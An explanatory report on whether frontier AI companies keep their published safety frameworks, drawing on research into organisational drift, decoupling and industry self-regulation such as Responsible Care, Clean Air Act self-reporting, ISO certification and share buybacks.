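# Do frontier AI companies carry out their safety frameworks as written?

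## What is a safety framework, and what would count as carrying it out?

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will manage the risk of catastrophe from its most capable models. The company names the dangerous abilities it will test for, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. It also names the protections it will have in place before it trains or releases a model with those abilities. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first such document in September 2023 and called it the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed that December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind later published its Frontier Safety Framework.

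The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and METR has also catalogued the results. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a framework, and four more joined them later. By December 2025 twelve companies had one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. A running list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, showed six signatories that had published nothing, Mistral AI and Zhipu AI among them. (IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on devices.)

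No law required the first companies to write safety frameworks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have since built on them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the policy as a "public commitment" not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards, while the announcement of the next major version (Anthropic, 2026) calls it a "voluntary framework". Both descriptions fit because a voluntary commitment is still a commitment, and outsiders can fairly ask whether a company did what it wrote.

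### The parts of a framework

METR compared the twelve documents and counted how many contain each of nine elements.

| Element | In plain words | Frameworks with it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of dangerous ability at which the company must add protections | 9 |
| Full elicitation | Tests that try to draw out everything the model can do | 7 |
| Timing of tests | When and how often the company tests | 9 |
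| Deployment safeguards | Measures against misuse, such as filters on answers | 12 |
| Security of model weights | Protection against theft of the files that make up the model | 11 |
| Conditions for halting release | When the company will hold a model back | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When the company will stop building it | 8 |
| Accountability | Who oversees the framework, inside and outside the company | 12 |
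| Rules for updating | How the company may change the document | 12 |

METR set a low bar for inclusion, counting whether an element is there and not how strong it is. Even so, the last rows show that four of the twelve companies (Amazon, xAI, Cohere and Naver) set no conditions for halting development, while all twelve kept a way to change their frameworks.

The companies mostly cover the same few dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. Cohere, which sells to businesses, instead concentrates on harms such as insecure code and discriminatory outputs. The thresholds vary more. Anthropic's 2025 version set its first CBRN threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such weapons. Google DeepMind's equivalent depends on how much a model would increase expected harm.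 xAI relies heavily on benchmark scores. Naver, Cohere and Nvidia have no capability thresholds, by METR's count, and instead grade models or uses by level of risk.

Microsoft, Cohere and Naver each make the final decision on a release internally. Executive officers or their delegates decide at Microsoft, the chief scientist decides at Cohere, and the board decides at Naver.

Companies' procedures for changing the framework itself also differ a good deal. Under Anthropic's 2025 version, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a separate trust. Anthropic must also publish the new text before it takes effect. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer must review changes, and the company publishes updates "where appropriate". OpenAI (2023) called its framework a living document in the first version, and changes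 go through the same internal process as any other decision under the framework.

The companies have used these powers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been at version 3.4 since July 2026. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework, which no longer fitted the systems it was building (The Next Web, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described the company as still working on a framework to codify its newer practices. Judging whether a company kept its word therefore requires knowing which version was in force at the time.

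### From a test result to a release

Most of the important promises in these documents are if-then commitments, which require stated safeguards to be in place if a model reaches a stated capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes its procedures in enough detail to follow one such commitment from start to finish. Biological weapons are the natural example because nearly every company covers them.

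The "if" is a threshold that OpenAI calls High. A model reaches it when it can meaningfully help a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures that help against what the same person could have done with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI bases the threshold on its idea of severe harm, which means an event that kills or badly injures people in the thousands, or does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

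Suppose OpenAI wants to release a new model. Staff first run automated tests that cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to the release of the agent, including practical problems such as how to fix a failed laboratory procedure. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its most capable settings, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. For each test, OpenAI has set in advance a score that would indicate that the model may have crossed the threshold.

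If the model beats that score, the Safety Advisory Group still has to judge whether it has crossed the threshold. The group is an internal panel whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints for one-year terms. It receives the results in a Capabilities Report and weighs them with everything else it knows, including how far it trusts the tests. It can find that the model has crossed the threshold or, if it wants more evidence, ask for a "deep dive", which might be a study in a real laboratory or an assessment by outside evaluators.

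If OpenAI finds that a model has crossed a capability threshold, it must have security controls against theft of the model. It must also have safeguards against misuse before anyone outside the company gets access. Staff list the plausible ways an attacker could use this release to cause severe harm. For each, they choose safeguards, a way to measure whether those work, and a level of performance that would be good enough. They might train the model to refuse harmful requests and resist jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to answer anyway), use monitors to catch the users who get through, or restrict the riskiest abilities to people whose identity the company has checked. Staff record all of this in a second document, the Safeguards Report, with an estimate of the remaining risk. Google DeepMind's counterpart is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe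 enough for a stated use.

The Safety Advisory Group reads the Safeguards Report and recommends release, asks for more testing, or calls for stronger safeguards or a more limited release. The chief executive, or someone they name, then decides. OpenAI specifies that the group cannot "filibuster" a release by withholding its opinion. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. For a major release of a High model, OpenAI commits to publishing what it tested, what it found, why it went ahead and which safeguards it put in place, though it may redact or summarise.

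Critical is the level above High. In biology, a model reaches it if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or could carry out the whole engineering of a biological threat without a human. OpenAI promises to halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. A promise to stop training or releasing models until the required safeguards exist is called a pause commitment, and it is the most expensive kind of promise a company can make.

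A competitor clause also lets OpenAI reduce the safeguards it requires if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must then disclose the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer.

In practice, companies have acted on these commitments more often because they could not rule out a danger than because they had proved one. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models could help novices make biological weapons. This is a sensible safety policy, but it makes the commitment harder to audit, because an outsider would have to judge whether a company became unsure at the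 right moment.

### Six things that can happen to a commitment

Whether a company kept a promise can have more answers than yes or no. Suppose a company promises that before it releases a model that crosses its biology threshold, an outside laboratory will spend four weeks trying to break the model's safeguards. One of its models then crosses the threshold, or is about to.

| Outcome | Definition | Invented example |
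|---|---|---|
| Kept | The company did what the text required, when it required it | The laboratory gets its four weeks, and the release follows |
| Kept late or in part | The company did some of it, or did it after the due moment | The laboratory gets ten days before the release and finishes the work afterwards |
| Reinterpreted | The text stands, but the company adopts a reading that few readers would have expected | The company opens the model to ten million subscribers and calls it a "preview", not a release |
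| Revised before due | The company changed or deleted the commitment before it would have had to keep it | The company strikes the sentence in March; the model crosses the threshold in June |
| Broken | The commitment stood, the moment came, and the company did not do it | The company releases the model with no outside test |
| Impossible to check from outside | The public record does not settle which of the above happened | The company announces that a laboratory did the work, and gives neither its name nor the dates |

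The distinction between the fourth and fifth outcomes matters most. Companies wrote the first frameworks with little experience of the models they were planning for, so some early promises were bound to be mistakes. Counting every deletion as a breach would punish companies for correcting those mistakes, but counting deletions as compliance would let any company keep a perfect record by removing each promise shortly before having to act on it. Revision is therefore a separate category, and the useful facts about a revision are how long before the promise came due the company made it and what the company knew by then.

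It can be hard to say when a commitment falls due. An if-then commitment falls due when its condition is met, but the company determines whether it has been met, and weeks may pass between a worrying first test and a formal finding. If the company changes its threshold in those weeks, then going by the dates, it revised the commitment before it fell due, though many people would judge this more harshly than an ordinary revision.

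Lateness also matters more for some promises than for others. Publishing a summary of test results a month late may have little effect, but if a filter against weapons questions goes live a month after the model does, the public has had a month of access to the unprotected model, which the promise was meant to prevent.

All six outcomes describe how a company's conduct compares with the wording of its commitment as it stood at the time, rather than with the commitment's purpose. A company can meet one without the other. The invented laboratory could satisfy the wording by spending its four weeks on questions that any model would refuse, but the public would learn nothing about the safeguards. Or a company might promise that staff will review suspicious conversations by hand every week, then replace the reviews with a monitor that catches more of them within the hour, which would make the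 model safer but still break the commitment.

The same difficulty arises in OpenAI's framework, which allows the chief executive to release a High model against the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. If he did so, whether he had also kept the promise to release only when safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk would depend on a judgement that the framework initially leaves to him. A release under the competitor clause would also follow the framework's wording, but people could disagree in good faith about whether it served the framework's purpose.

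### How little outsiders know

Bengio and colleagues consider the frameworks the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that AI companies now use. They report that outside assessments of compliance were still limited in February 2026 because most of the frameworks were recent, companies had made little information public, and there were no standardised external audits. They also identify a gap in the evidence on how far companies are meeting their voluntary commitments and what obstacles they face in doing so.

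Vague wording adds to the trouble. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, conclude that it makes it hard to determine whether companies have kept their commitments at all. (Murray also led a chapter of the *International AI Safety Report*, so the two judgements are not wholly independent.)

There is somewhat more evidence about older promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores sixteen companies on pledges from 2023. Bengio and colleagues cite research that found uneven fulfilment of earlier voluntary commitments, and they infer that adherence to the frameworks will probably also vary between companies and between kinds of risk. That is a reasonable guess by analogy, but they had no measurements of adherence to the frameworks themselves.

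Revisions to a safety framework are easier to see than breaches of it. When a company revises its framework, it publishes the new text, and anyone can compare it with the old one. A skipped test or a missing safeguard usually comes to light only if the company admits it, an employee talks, or something goes wrong. Such an admission is good evidence because it goes against the company's interest, unlike an assurance that all is well. Any count from the public record will therefore tend to overrepresent revisions and underrepresent breaches, and it will make the companies that disclose the most look worse than they are.

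## How do written plans turn into something else inside organisations?

A company can break a written commitment without anyone there deciding to. Since the 1970s, political scientists, sociologists and management researchers have studied how this happens, mostly in government agencies, large firms and the armed forces. Safety frameworks are newer, but they are also plans that a few people write and many others have to carry out, usually with a release date approaching.

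### Intended and realised strategy

The management scholar Henry Mintzberg defined a strategy as "a pattern in a stream of decisions", rather than as a plan, the usual meaning, so that he could study what organisations had actually done (*Patterns in Strategy Formation*, 1978). *Of strategies, deliberate and emergent* (Mintzberg and Waters, 1985) built a vocabulary on that definition. Intended strategy is what an organisation's leaders planned, and unrealised strategy is the part of that plan that never happens. Emergent strategy is a pattern in the organisation's conduct that its leaders did not plan. Realised strategy is everything the organisation ended up doing, planned or not.

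Mintzberg and Waters also set out three conditions for a perfectly deliberate strategy. The leaders must have had precise intentions, detailed enough that nobody could doubt what they wanted before anyone acted. Virtually everyone in the organisation must have shared those intentions. And no market, technology or government may have interfered, so the organisation must have predicted its surroundings perfectly, controlled them, or found them entirely harmless. Mintzberg and Waters did not expect any real strategy to meet all three conditions. An AI company doesn't control its surroundings, because its rivals choose their own release dates and its own models sometimes turn out to have abilities that nobody forecast.

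Real strategies fall somewhere between deliberate and emergent. *From Autonomous Strategic Behaviour to Emergent Strategy*, a McGill doctoral thesis (Mirabeau, 2009), summarises eight types described by Mintzberg and Waters, four of which matter for safety frameworks. In a planned strategy, leaders spell out what they want and use formal controls to get it. In an umbrella strategy, they set boundaries or targets and let others fill in the details. In a process strategy, they control matters such as hiring and structure, and leave the strategy's content to the people they have put in place. In an imposed strategy, the outside environment dictates what the organisation does.

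Most frameworks mix three kinds of strategy. A promise to test a model every six months is planned strategy, a promise of "adequate" safeguards is umbrella strategy, and a rule about who signs off a release is process strategy. An outsider can check the six-monthly tests against a calendar, but has to find out what the staff took "adequate" to mean before checking the safeguards.

Mintzberg and his colleagues found their patterns by listing an organisation's actions by date, looking for periods of consistent action, and then working out why each period began and ended. According to Mintzberg's *Tracking Strategies*, the studies usually covered three or four decades, and one covered 150 years. They examined six businesses, two government cases, an architectural firm, a university and one of its professors.

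He studied one of these organisations, the National Film Board of Canada, over the period from 1939 to 1975. One of the board's films ran longer than its makers had planned, so the board had to distribute it through cinemas, and in doing so learned how to market long films. Other film-makers took up the idea of making long films, and eventually the board had a feature-film strategy that its management had never drawn up. A safety practice at an AI company can grow in the same way, when one engineer tries a test and another team copies it. The practice could start or stop without anyone having to amend the framework.

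### Many points of agreement

In 1973 the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky published *Implementation*, a study of a federal programme to create jobs for minority workers in Oakland, California. The Economic Development Administration (EDA) was to fund an aircraft hangar and terminal, and a private company would then lease the terminal, expand and hire. *The EDA in Oakland* recounts that the programme had its money, local officials seemed to favour it and there was little open conflict. Yet after several years almost nothing had happened. Pressman and Wildavsky concluded that the causes were "of a prosaic and everyday character".

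They counted 70 separate agreements that the participants had to reach. If each agreement has the same chance *p* of going through, independently of the others, then the chance that all *n* go through is *pⁿ*. Even when *p* is high, *pⁿ* falls quickly as *n* grows.

| Chance that each step succeeds | All of 10 steps | All of 30 steps | All of 70 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 4% | under 0.1% |
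| 95% | 60% | 21% | 3% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 49% |

Taken literally, the arithmetic makes the success of any federal programme a paradox, as Alexander (2008) points out in *Improbable Implementation*. He notes that Bowen had already relaxed the assumption that the steps are independent. People usually ask again after a refusal, and they settle several questions in one negotiation. Suppose that each of the 70 steps has a 95% chance of success, and that a failed step gets one more try at the same odds. Each step then succeeds 99.75% of the time, and the whole chain succeeds 84% of the time instead of 3%. Long chains are therefore much less of a problem for an organisation that has time for second tries, but an AI company in the last week before a launch may not have that time.

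OpenAI's procedure for a model at its High threshold runs to about ten steps, by a rough count, from the first automated tests to the published account of the release. If staff managed each step properly 95% of the time, with no second tries, they would complete the whole procedure for six models in ten. (The 95% is only an illustration. Nobody outside the company knows the real figure.)

In Oakland, a missing agreement meant that nobody built the hangar. At an AI company, a stalled review holds a model back only if the release needs a signature; otherwise the company can release the model without the review. Under OpenAI's rules, its advisory group cannot block a release by withholding an opinion, so a release can go ahead without the group's review.

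### The discretion of the people who apply the rule

Even when managers agree on a plan, their staff may do something different. Michael Lipsky, a political scientist, studied teachers, police officers and welfare workers in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). These workers apply general rules to particular cases. They have more cases than they have time for, and their supervisors cannot watch most of what they do. They cope by developing routines, such as sorting people into rough categories, putting off hard cases, and focusing on cases where their effort is likely to succeed. Lipsky argued that these routines, added together, are the policy the public actually gets.

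The people who test AI models have discretion of this sort. A company may require them to draw out everything a model can do, but nobody can try everything. With five days left, the testers have to decide which tasks to drop and whether to rerun a test that gave an odd result. If they settle on a shorter set of tests because it usually gives the same results, the shorter set becomes the company's practice. This can happen without anyone being careless or cynical. A worried tester can also use this discretion to run more tests than the rule requires. AI testers have an advantage over welfare office staff because there are far fewer of them and they can take a problem to someone senior the same day.

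Najam reviewed three decades of research on how governments carry out domestic policy and sorted the reasons for success and failure into five groups: the content of the policy, the institutions around it, the commitment of the people who carry it out, their capacity, and the support of the groups it affects. A company that publishes a safety framework has dealt with the first of these, the content of the policy.

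### Decoupling

Sometimes the gap between policy and practice lasts because it is useful to the organisation. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained how this happens in a 1977 article. Organisations adopt certain formal structures because outsiders such as funders and regulators see them as signs of a properly run organisation. Some of these structures then get in the way of daily work. Dropping them would damage the organisation's reputation, but following them would reduce its output. Managers can avoid this choice by keeping the structures separate from the work, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. To do so, managers leave goals vague, inspect lightly, and trust that everyone is acting in good faith.

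Mirabeau's thesis describes how the support division of a large telecommunications company set out in the late 1990s to win a gold accreditation for quality management. The division organised much of its internal communication around the scheme's seven headings, and staff recalled an internal audit. The outside assessment never took place, but the division kept using the scheme's vocabulary.

Decoupling, where a company's practice departs from its written policy, can be unintentional. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them, and found that firms under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Managers tended to decouple on purpose where outsiders knew much less than the firm did. Decoupling tended to happen unintentionally where outsiders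 wanted incompatible things and managers disagreed about how to read the situation. Both conditions hold for AI companies, since outsiders know little about what happens before a release, and customers, investors, governments and safety researchers all want different things. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether an AI company is decoupling on purpose.

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that concentrating on the gap between policy and practice has hidden a more common and more consequential gap between means and ends. An organisation may do everything in its policy and still not achieve what the policy was for. In the same way, an AI company can meet the wording of a commitment and miss its purpose. Bromley and Powell expect this gap where people cannot easily tell whether the means produce the end. When an organisation tries to monitor such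 work anyway, they write, its internal structure grows more complex, it reforms itself perpetually, and it often diverts resources from its core goals.

Getting an organisation to follow its rules more closely may make the rules less effective. *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?* (Haack and Schoeneborn, 2014) comments on an article in which Frank Wijen made this argument about environmental and social standards. He argued that when outsiders can't see what works, people who want real compliance write uniform, concrete rules and attach strong incentives to them. But rigid rules fit complicated problems badly and leave staff little room to adapt. The argument is theoretical, but it is a serious one for anyone who wants AI companies to write more precise commitments, because precision makes a commitment easier to check but also locks in any mistakes in it.

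### Drift

In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, an army officer turned organisational researcher, described another way that practice can diverge from rules. On 14 April 1994, two American fighter jets shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in clear weather, killing all 26 people on board. Snook found three years of small adjustments, but no single failure large enough to explain the shootdown.

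Planners wrote tight rules for the no-fly zone before anyone knew how operations there would go. The dangers they had planned for rarely appeared, and following the rules took time, so each unit adapted them to its own work. For example, written orders kept all other aircraft out of the zone until fighters had swept it, but it was accepted practice for the helicopters to go in earlier. The helicopters also stayed on a different radio frequency from the fighters. Because nothing went wrong, these adaptations became normal, and newcomers learned them as the way things were done. Snook called this process practical drift. Each unit still assumed that the others followed the written rules, which did no harm until one morning when the fighter pilots' decisions depended on what the helicopters were doing.

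In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way engineers came to accept increasing damage to the space shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed the rockets' joints, and the design allowed for no damage to them from hot gas. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and flew again. When worse damage appeared, they repeated the analysis and accepted that too. Each decision became the precedent for the next, until everyone expected damage that the designers had ruled out. In January 1986, on the night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the contractor that built the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather, and their managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart the next day, killing its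 crew of seven.

The helicopter units had moved away from the written rule, while NASA's engineers had mostly followed theirs and moved the limit of acceptable risk through the analyses and reviews the agency required. An AI company could do either. Its staff might quietly shorten a test, as the helicopter crews might have done, or the company might redefine a threshold by memo and vote each time a new model came close to it, without ever breaking a commitment.

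Snook and Vaughan each started with a disaster and worked backwards to its causes. Many organisations probably drift from their written plans for years without an accident, but few people write books about them. The two studies are therefore good evidence of how drift works, but not of how often it leads to an accident.

### What helps a plan survive

*Planned or Prioritized?* (Hickson, Miller and Wilson, 2003) examined 55 cases in which organisations carried out a major decision, and identified two approaches that seemed to improve the chance of success. In the first, managers who have experience with the kind of task involved can specify the steps and assign the resources in advance. In the second, people in the organisation are receptive to the decision, so managers can give it priority. Organisations that combined the two approaches did best, and those that used neither were generally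 less successful.

A year later, the same three researchers reported in *Beyond planning* (Miller, Wilson and Hickson, 2004) that strength in either experience or readiness may be enough. They illustrate this with two cases: sound experience can get a decision implemented in a fairly unreceptive organisation, and a ready organisation can succeed at something it has never done.

In 2023, no company had experience of carrying out a safety framework. If these findings apply, a great deal depended on readiness, which here means how willing the rest of the company was to let safety work come first. But the findings may not fully apply to safety frameworks, because they are associations across a few dozen cases and concern decisions that managers took to get something done. A safety framework is partly a decision to hold back, and a company that is very ready to build a monitoring system can still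 be unready to delay a product.

Mirabeau followed projects in the telecommunications company's support division from 1997 to 2006. Of the 17 projects that grew out of the official strategy, 15 became established and two, including the gold accreditation, came to nothing. Another seven began outside the official strategy. Five lasted long enough to change it, and two did not last.

One project that lasted began in 1999, when a director assigned three people to make a single troublesome product easier to support. This clashed with official policy, under which engineers were supposed to charge all of their time to customers' cases and every product was supposed to get the same standard service. The director kept the team separate so that daily emergencies would not take up all its time. In 2000 the team began sharing tools with another line of business, and a design group paid for some of its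 time. By 2001 the division had made "product supportability" an official objective for every line of business.

Mirabeau and Maguire (2013) turned this material into a general account in *From Autonomous Strategic Behavior to Emergent Strategy*. Somebody starts a project, and its backers win wider support for it, present it as consistent with the existing strategy, and finally get it built into the organisation's structure. In the thesis, projects fade when their backers fail at any of the last three steps. A useful safety practice that depends on one enthusiastic team could disappear for the same reasons. People can also describe a weakened safeguard as what the company meant all along, just as backers do with a new project.

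### Do most strategies fail?

Business books often suggest that hardly any plans are carried out as intended. Oregon State University's *Intended and Realized Strategies*, a textbook chapter, credits Mintzberg with finding that organisations realise only 10 to 30% of their intended strategy. It is hard to see how he could have calculated a percentage from his studies, which followed about ten organisations, one at a time, to look for patterns. Other writers claim that 50 to 90% of strategic initiatives fail.

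Cândido and Santos (2015), in *Strategy implementation*, tried to find out where such figures come from. They searched academic databases, consultancies' websites and library catalogues in several countries, and sent more than 45 emails to find reports that others had quoted. They could not obtain some of the most quoted reports. Some authors had cited sources that supported a number only with "experience" or "interviews", and others had misread their sources.

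Cândido and Santos found estimates of how often initiatives fail that ranged from 7% to 90%. Most of the high estimates came from consulting firms, which sell services to managers worried about failure. The estimates also seemed to fall over time. Cândido and Santos concluded that the true rate remains unknown, but they still thought that too many initiatives fail.

They counted a strategy as a failure if the organisation never carried it out or did so with poor results, so a company that followed its plan exactly and lost money would count as a failure. This literature doesn't give a normal rate at which organisations keep to written plans, so nobody can say whether the AI companies do better or worse than the usual firm. Mirabeau's 15 projects out of 17 are at least a reminder that organisations often do what they planned, although they come from one division of one company, and a project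 is smaller than a strategy.

### Learning or erosion?

Mintzberg and Waters thought organisations needed some departure from plan. They saw emergent strategy as the way an organisation learns, with people acting, seeing what happens, and settling on what works. Wildavsky moved towards a similar view after the Oakland study. In a chapter for a later edition of *Implementation*, he and Giandomenico Majone argued that policy designers cannot foresee every constraint, so the people who carry out a policy discover the constraints as they go and reshape it. Miller and colleagues observe that a big decision can take a firm past the point where it can plan with confidence.

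This argument is strong for safety frameworks, because a company that had refused to change a word since 2023 would still be carrying out its early mistakes. But erosion can feel like learning to the people doing it. NASA's engineers thought they were learning about O-rings, and in a narrow sense they were, since every flight gave them more data.

An outsider who wants to tell learning from erosion can first look at what the company knew before it changed the requirement. Learning starts from a finding that somebody can name and date, such as that a test measured the wrong skill or that a filter stopped thousands of biology students and no attackers. If the only new information was that the requirement was about to delay a product, the change looks more like erosion. It also helps to know what replaced the old requirement and whether anyone tested the replacement against the same danger.

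Whether revisions tighten or loosen the rules is also evidence of whether a company is learning. In 2005 the president of Mirabeau's telecommunications company asked customers what they wanted from technical support, and they said they wanted faults fixed quickly. He cut the time limit to 48 hours, from 30 days for major faults and 180 days for minor ones, which made his own staff's work much harder. A company that is learning should sometimes find that its rules were too lax, so a long run of revisions that all make its work easier needs explaining. The explanation can be innocent, since a company that deliberately began with over-cautious rules would mostly relax them later.

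In Snook's account, the helicopter crews' habits were dangerous largely because the fighter pilots were still relying on the written rule. Similarly, if testers shorten a procedure without telling anyone, everyone else will keep relying on a test that is no longer run as written. Telling the board and the public would let them object or take precautions of their own.

An organisation can justify every change to a plan in writing and still lose track of how far it has moved from the original. NASA justified, reviewed and signed off every step towards the last Challenger launch, and each step was small when the engineers compared it with the one before. To see the total change, they would have had to go back to the original design, which allowed for no O-ring erosion at all. Likewise, a reader who compares the latest version of a safety framework only with the previous one can find every change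 reasonable and still miss how much the company has given up since the first version.

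## Which features made written commitments stick in other industries?

Researchers have tracked written commitments in several industries to see which ones companies carried out. The best studies cover hundreds of companies, so researchers can compare those that followed through with those that did not, which they can't do with a history of one disaster. But none of the studies was an experiment. Companies chose what to promise and how closely outsiders could watch, so a company that invited an auditor in might have kept its commitments anyway.

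### A code without targets or inspectors

The American chemical industry lost much of the public's trust during the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% over the decade. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful companies suffered for the accidents of careless ones. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association set up Responsible Care, a programme it made every member adopt.

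Members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required certain activities and specialist staff but did not set limits on pollution. For example, a company had to show "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which it could do by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association did not require outside checks, and by the late 1990s it had never expelled a member for falling short.

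King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the toxic emissions reports that American plants had been filing with the government since 1987. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies and ran through 1996. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was and compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of the same size in the same line of business.

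Members improved no faster than non-members. In some models they improved more slowly, but the gap was not statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they were more confident that membership had not helped than that it had done harm. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a member could truthfully report great progress that had little to do with the programme.

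The result has some weaknesses. Members started with higher reported emissions than other companies, though this may only reflect more careful reporting. The study measured toxic emissions but not accidents or workers' injuries, which the codes also covered. After 1990, non-members began improving faster while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it, in which case comparing members with non-members would understate its effect.

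King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with nuclear power, where the political scientist Joseph Rees credited an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice gave the government's nuclear regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. But nuclear power also had fewer companies, and regulation limited the competition between them. Because the two industries differed in all these ways, nobody can tell from the comparison how much the regulator mattered by itself.

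The chemical industry later replaced Responsible Care's old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, as it pointed out in its reply to the research, reported in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King has since said, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that the more effective programmes of this kind share three features: pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum where members can negotiate new rules. The forum matters because a programme that cannot change its rules will eventually have some that nobody wants to follow.

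### What inspection adds

If Responsible Care failed partly because it lacked inspectors, companies under closer watch should keep more of their promises. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, looked for this pattern among American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some of these plants had committed to look for their own violations of environmental law and report them to the government.

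Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators heavily inspected both them and their competitors, or if they had volunteered without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to do what they had promised, which is a problem for using such commitments to reform bad performers. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

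Inspections helped and threats did not. A plausible explanation is that a company that makes a promise to relieve pressure from a regulator gets what it wants as soon as it makes the promise, while steady inspections continue afterward. The study cannot settle this, because regulators don't choose which plants to inspect or threaten at random, and they may threaten the plants they already distrust.

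Customers can also monitor whether companies keep their commitments. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes standards for managing quality and environmental effects, and a company gets a certificate after an outside auditor has checked its management system. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied certified firms in China and found that they still chose how far to comply. Their compliance depended on what their customers wanted, how closely customers monitored them, what sanctions they expected from customers, and what the firms were capable of.

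Aravind and Christmann (2011) compared facilities certified under ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management, and found that those that implemented it well had better environmental performance than those that implemented it poorly. Well-run facilities may also pollute less for other reasons, so this does not prove that the standard caused the difference. It does suggest that an auditor's certificate omits much of what outsiders want to know about a facility.

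An audit can check a company's data without checking whether the company is on course to meet its commitment. *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) reports that about seven in ten of the large American companies in the S&P 500 paid for independent assurance of their main emissions figures in 2024. Such assurance confirms that somebody has reviewed the data, but even excellent data can show that a company will miss its target.

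### Power and ownership inside the company

Companies can also fail to carry out promises that pose no technical difficulty. When a company announces a share buyback, its board authorises managers to spend the company's cash on its own shares, and the share price usually rises. The plan states how many shares the company may buy, but not when. Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, studied 412 large and medium-sized American companies that adopted 544 of these plans between September 1986 and December 1990. They tracked how many of the available shares each company bought in each of the next five years.

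In an average year with a buyback plan open, a company bought about 9% of the shares it could have bought. It bought fewer if its chief executive dominated the board, because managers usually prefer to keep control of spare cash and a weak board lets them. Westphal and Zajac judged dominance by how long the chief executive had served compared with the directors, how many directors had joined after the chief executive took office, whether the chief executive also chaired the board, and how many shares the directors owned.

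Companies also bought back fewer shares if their directors sat on the boards of other companies that had announced buybacks and not carried them out. Many companies had adopted long-term incentive plans, which tie executives' pay to performance, but 54% of those plans never granted any shares. Companies that had left such a plan unused were more likely to leave a buyback unfinished, which suggests that an organisation can learn that nothing happens when it ignores its own announcements.

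These effects are small. In the main model, companies whose chief executive was one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) more powerful than average bought about 0.4 percentage points fewer of the available shares each year, against an average of 9%. Authorising a purchase is also not a promise to make it, and the company may find a better use for the money. The finance professor David Ikenberry argues in the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Study: Some stock repurchase plans just empty promises* that plans meant to mislead investors are rare and that the vast majority are well intentioned.

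Westphal and Zajac had already found the same pattern in executive pay in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (1994). Companies with powerful chief executives or poor past performance were especially likely to adopt a long-term incentive plan and not use it. Early adopters were more likely to intend to use their plans, while later adopters seemed more interested in looking respectable. In *Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (1998), a study of more than 400 companies over ten years, they found that share prices could rise on news of a plan even if the company never put it into effect, and that adopting a plan without using it could head off more serious reforms.

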